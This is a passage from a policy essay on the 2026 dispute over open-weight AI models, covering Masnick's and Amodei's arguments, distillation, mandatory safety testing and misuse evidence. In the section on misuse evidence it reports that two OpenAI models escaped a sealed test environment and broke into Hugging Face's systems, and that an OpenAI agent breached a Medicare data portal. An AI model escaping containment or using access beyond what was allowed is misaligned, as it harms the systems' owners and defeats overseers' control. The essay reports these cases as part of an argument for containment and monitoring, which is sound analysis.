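The developer of an open-weight model pays to train it and then lets others run it. Meta can draw on its advertising income, so a platform of the kind Masnick criticizes is paying for some of the openness he wants. Arcee, which had 26 employees, reportedly spent $20 million on its model. Moonshot sells access to its models, and Simon Willison reports that its Kimi K3.1 Pro launched at $2 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. But once the weights are public, other hosts can offer the same model for less unless the licence prevents it. daily.dev's *Open weights are quietly closing up*, a summary of a post by Martin Alderson, notes that Kimi and Mistral have added restrictive licence conditions and that Alibaba increasingly offers its models only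 through its own service.

Dean Ball sees a threat to investment in closed models too. In July 2026, he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" (cloudmagazin, 2026). He granted that they spread existing capabilities about as quickly as closed models do, but he worried that if a free competitor soon matches every leading model, companies cannot earn back the billions they spend on training, and investors will stop funding the next generation. On this view, open weights lead towards state provision, because governments would have to replace the private funding.

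By then Ball had become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, and OpenAI would gain from weaker competition from open models. Axios reports that David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Ball had predicted that the administration would make it legally risky to use Chinese models, and he clarified that he did not think discouraging their use without good justification was a good idea. His job at OpenAI is a reason to check his argument, but it does not make the argument wrong.

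Defenders of open models welcome the pressure on prices that worries Ball. Alderson compares open-weight models to generic medicines, which keep the makers of branded drugs from charging whatever they like. He relies on the theory of contestable markets, which holds that even a few dominant firms must keep prices down if a rival could easily enter. He expects that without open models, a small group of Western and Chinese companies would keep most of the gains that now go to users. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) also warns that relying on a few closed models weakens competition. Open models also make it harder for a company to exploit lock-in, because customers it mistreats could take their files to a model that nobody can withdraw.

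The comparison with medicines also shows where Ball's argument is strongest. A patent gives a drug company years of protection before generic versions arrive, and sales during that period pay for research. By Raschka's measure, the developer of a leading AI model has about three months. Distillation can shorten that period further by letting a follower train its model on the leader's outputs.

But customers pay for more than a benchmark score, and cheaper rivals have not wiped out the market for closed models. According to Mozilla, the best open model in September scored three points below the closed leader at 60% of the price, and the top four models were still closed. Ball would need to show that closed models' remaining advantage earns too little to fund the next model, but his reported remarks include no evidence of this. Alexander suspects the opposite, that open releases will prove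 unsustainable.

Masnick could accept slower progress more easily than OpenAI could, because he wants tools that people control and thinks local models are already good enough for many such tools. State funding would not necessarily defeat his purpose. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. A government that pays for such a model can decide what goes into it and whether to fund another, but it cannot take back the copies people already have.

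## Why does he distrust AI safety rules, and what do their defenders answer?

Masnick expects AI safety rules to protect the largest companies from cheaper rivals, and he suspects those companies of exaggerating the danger. He argued this in Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (29 July 2026). Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing of powerful models and a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Masnick agrees that testing matters, but he thinks the crackdown would only hurt Anthropic's competitors and that mandatory tests could do the same.

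### The dispute of July 2026

The dispute began with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, it nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of their cost. The Trump administration considered restricting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described distillation as theft and said the government could sanction foreign companies that distilled American companies' models.

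Much of the industry objected. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and Microsoft led an open letter dated 24 July that urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, reports 35 initial signatories, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports 235 by 2 August. Google and OpenAI signed a few days late, after their absence had made the news. Anthropic, which had never released an open-weight model, did not sign.

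In an explanation Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for permanent military superiority or for repression. His second is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems, meaning that they act against their developers' intentions. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would address neither fear, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He granted that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal.

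Amodei asked instead for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, a crackdown on "industrial-scale" distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models before release. Masnick thinks the chip controls have their own problems but accepts that they do not target a rival's business model. He acknowledges that the tests would cover closed models, including Anthropic's Claude.

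### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers, and trains another model to answer similarly. The developer never sees the first model's weights. The method takes much less computing power than training from scratch.

Masnick calls this a form of learning. He regards training on books and websites as a kind of reading, and he thinks a model does something similar when it adjusts its answers after comparing them with another model's. He finds the industry's complaint hypocritical because the leading companies trained on whatever text they could get. Anthropic itself paid authors a large settlement over a library of pirated books.

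This is a reasonable reply to Bessent, but Amodei's case does not depend on calling distillation theft. He argues that distillation lets Chinese developers build much better models than their chip supply would otherwise allow, and so partly evade the export controls.

Masnick's stronger objection is that the crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety. He writes in Techdirt that a test would find a dangerous capability however the model had acquired it, so if Amodei trusts tests, he has no reason to restrict distillation as well. This argument answers Amodei's fear of misuse but not his fear of authoritarian governments. A government that secretly trains a model for its army will not submit it to an American test, and Amodei thinks the most dangerous model may be one of that kind.

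Amodei says distillation can bring China within a few months of the American frontier, but he does not estimate how far behind China would be without it, so it is hard to tell how much the crackdown on distillation would improve security. The harm to users is clearer, because many of the companies he wants to stop from distilling also release open-weight models, which would probably get worse.

Treating distillation as theft could also restrict models that developers had built independently, advocates of open models told Axios for *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. It can be hard to establish whether a model was distilled from another. Some people claimed that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5, but several people told Masnick that they did not see how, since Fable 5 had been available for so short a time. The industry letter asks policymakers not to confuse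 legitimate distillation with misappropriation. Amodei also wants targeted measures, but he does not say how large an operation must be to count as industrial.

### Who could afford the tests?

Masnick warns that mandatory testing can turn into expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can manage, which would leave the market to a few providers. Amodei responds by welcoming industry proposals to test only the most capable models and exempt less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities.

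California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a similar limit. According to a California State Assembly analysis, its requirements applied only to models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train. Arcee's model reportedly cost $20 million, well below that limit. So a law can spare small developers if legislators write the exemption well and keep it up to date. A limit based on cost goes out of date as training gets cheaper. Legislators could avoid this by basing the limit on capability, but then someone would have to test a model to learn whether it is exempt.

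The same test would also be harder for open models to pass. If a closed model gives dangerous answers, its developer can block them, monitor how customers use the model, or sell access only to customers it has vetted. None of this works for a model that anyone can download and modify, so its developer would have to change the model itself or keep it private. Amodei hopes that research on "modular training strategies", which Anthropic has carried out with AE Studio, will make open models safer. Masnick does not mention that the test would be harder for open models, although this supports his suspicion better than the cost of paperwork does. Amodei could reply that open models would face a heavier burden because they are riskier.

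Where the rules apply matters as much as what they cost. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, points out that most developers of leading open-weight models are outside Washington's reach. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thinks China may agree to tests for biological weapons risks, because preventing such weapons is in its interest too. If China refused, American developers of open models would face tests that China's Moonshot could ignore. Masnick fears this kind of result from any restriction on open models. He compares them to Linux, the free operating system that came to run much of the internet, and expects developers to build the next generation of software on Chinese models if American policy holds back the alternatives.

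### When someone finds a flaw

The industry letter argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while open weights let many researchers find weaknesses and develop safeguards. Masnick agrees, and compares the argument to an old one about open-source software. Publishing a program's code helps attackers find its flaws, but he says it has also led people to fix them sooner. He says Amodei offers little evidence for treating AI as different.

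Amodei doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers in biology, for example. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials. Defending against the virus would take years even in the best case, as it did under Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. He presents this as a worry to be settled by testing. Masnick calls it "a bit of fear-mongering".

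An important weakness in the comparison with software is that fixing an open-weight model doesn't stop people from misusing the old version. People who run web servers have good reason to install security fixes because the flaws put them at risk. But after researchers make a model refuse to help with attacks, someone planning one can keep using the earlier version, and nobody can recall the copies. Openness can still improve the next model, and researchers value being able to study and modify models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem" for research.

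Moderation filters fail the victims of a cyberattack or a pathogen for the same reason they fail victims of revenge pornography, which is that the victims have not chosen anything. In 2019 Masnick left the most harmful illegal content mainly to the police, and in July 2026 he took a similar line on AI, writing that Americans have tended to let a technology proceed and then work out how to limit its dangers, and that vetting technologies in advance tends not to work well. That approach suits harms that people can stop or repair afterwards, but it is a poor fit for a pandemic.

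Krikorian has a better argument against relying on closed models. He writes that a company can cut off only its own customers, and that the attackers Amodei worries about were never customers. Nobody can switch off all of the two million open models already on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. The claim about customers goes too far, since criminals can open accounts too. But he is right that controls on closed models lose much of their value once a downloadable model can do the same work.

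### What the evidence on misuse supports

Open-weight models may take only about half a year to match closed models at cyberattacks, based on the gap measured in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026). In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models, as *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) reports for the campaign group ControlAI. "Critical" is the most dangerous rating in OpenAI's own safety framework. If the gap stays the same, open-weight models could reach that level around February or March 2027. Until then, defenders can use the stronger closed models to find and repair flaws. This is a reason to keep some models closed at first, but doing so helps only for a limited time.

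Closed models have done damage as well. *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models escaped a sealed environment during an internal cybersecurity test, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026).

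These incidents support the letter's warning that closed models are not inherently safe. They do not show that open models are safer, because a downloaded model with the same abilities could do the same things with nobody watching it. But they weaken the case for trusting companies to supervise themselves, as does a *Financial Times* report, cited by Bilge, that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for judging whether its models were too dangerous. Amodei's proposal would require testing of closed models too, but a rule that only requires tests before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which began during a test. To prevent a breach like that, developers would also have to contain and monitor unreleased models.

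The evidence on biology is less clear. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not turn beginners into capable biologists, but weak evidence about people with training or the much stronger models released since. Platformer mentions that scientists have used AI to engineer new viruses, though none that threaten humans. By September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* treated the model as having reached the company's risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons of known kinds.

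Masnick can fairly object that this last judgement comes from Anthropic itself. Independent tests would be the obvious way to check it, and both men say testing matters.

### Do the warnings serve Anthropic?

Masnick writes that Anthropic often seems to treat "crying wolf" as a marketing strategy. He finds it convenient that the warnings, even if partly true, also justify restricting cheaper models that users can control. David Sacks, the White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Doctorow made a similar charge against the American AI companies as a group in September, in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (2026). He thinks they would like protection from Chinese competition.

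Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 10% or more. Alexander also says that today's company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote, many of them before taking any job in AI. The researchers' answers are hard to explain as a sales technique, though the survey does not show that they are right.

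Krikorian suggests that the loudest safety arguments arrived around the time that models became cheap, yet he also recalls that Amodei told Congress in 2023, three years before Kimi K3 appeared, that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". Anthropic was already selling closed models when he said this, so the date does not rule out self-interest, but it does make it less likely that Amodei invented the argument to deal with a new competitor.

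Anthropic has also asked for rules that would bind Anthropic itself. Axios reports that it endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions. On 28 July, a day after publishing his statement, Amodei was among 1,324 employees of leading AI companies whose names appeared on "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that called for the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI research. Robert O'Callahan (2026), who also signed, insists in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. In September Amodei went further and proposed that AI companies slow down their most advanced research.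 Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, criticized him for not going far enough.

A cynic could answer that a slowdown suits whoever is ahead, and that a large company can bear tests that a small one cannot. Sincere people can also favour rules that happen to make them richer. But the companies behind the open letter have interests too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model, and Meta was behind in the race. Masnick doubts Mark Zuckerberg's sincerity, yet he agreed with "basically everything" in a long passage by Zuckerberg on open models and distillation. By the same standard, Amodei's motives do not defeat Amodei's argument.

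### How powerful does Masnick think AI is?

Masnick considers the danger low, and he also has a modest view of what AI can do. In June 2026, before the dispute, he wrote on Techdirt that AI tools are powerful and important but limited in their usefulness. In July he wrote that the US government had been "freaking out over nothing" about Fable 5, which went offline for a time as a result. The episode is a good example of the government pressure on closed models that he had warned about in June, though he mentions it only in passing. He dismissed "superintelligence" in August, which suggests that the dispute did not change his mind.

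Some of his evidence comes from his own work. Early in 2026 he tried to get AI tools to write a passable Techdirt article, giving them detailed instructions and a lot of supporting software, and concluded that they could not. In Techdirt (2026), an August post about how he uses AI, he reports that he has repeated the test several times and reached the same conclusion, even though the models have improved.

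METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found much faster progress on technical work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that public models had a 50% success rate on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The figure was about one hour in March 2025, and METR estimates that it doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These results are compatible with Masnick's because METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a model can program very well even if it writes poor columns. Programming ability matters far more than writing ability when judging the risk of cyberattacks.

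METR's results on long software tasks make it unsafe to assume that AI tools will stay weak, though they do not prove that superintelligence is near, and METR did not measure whether a model would try to harm anyone. Masnick hopes that the next generation of local models will be more reliable. His August post explains that he usually has Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, both closed models, review his drafts. He is trying to rely more on Gemma 4, which runs on his own computer, but finds it less useful for complicated arguments. More reliable local models would also be more useful to an attacker, and their developers could not take them back.
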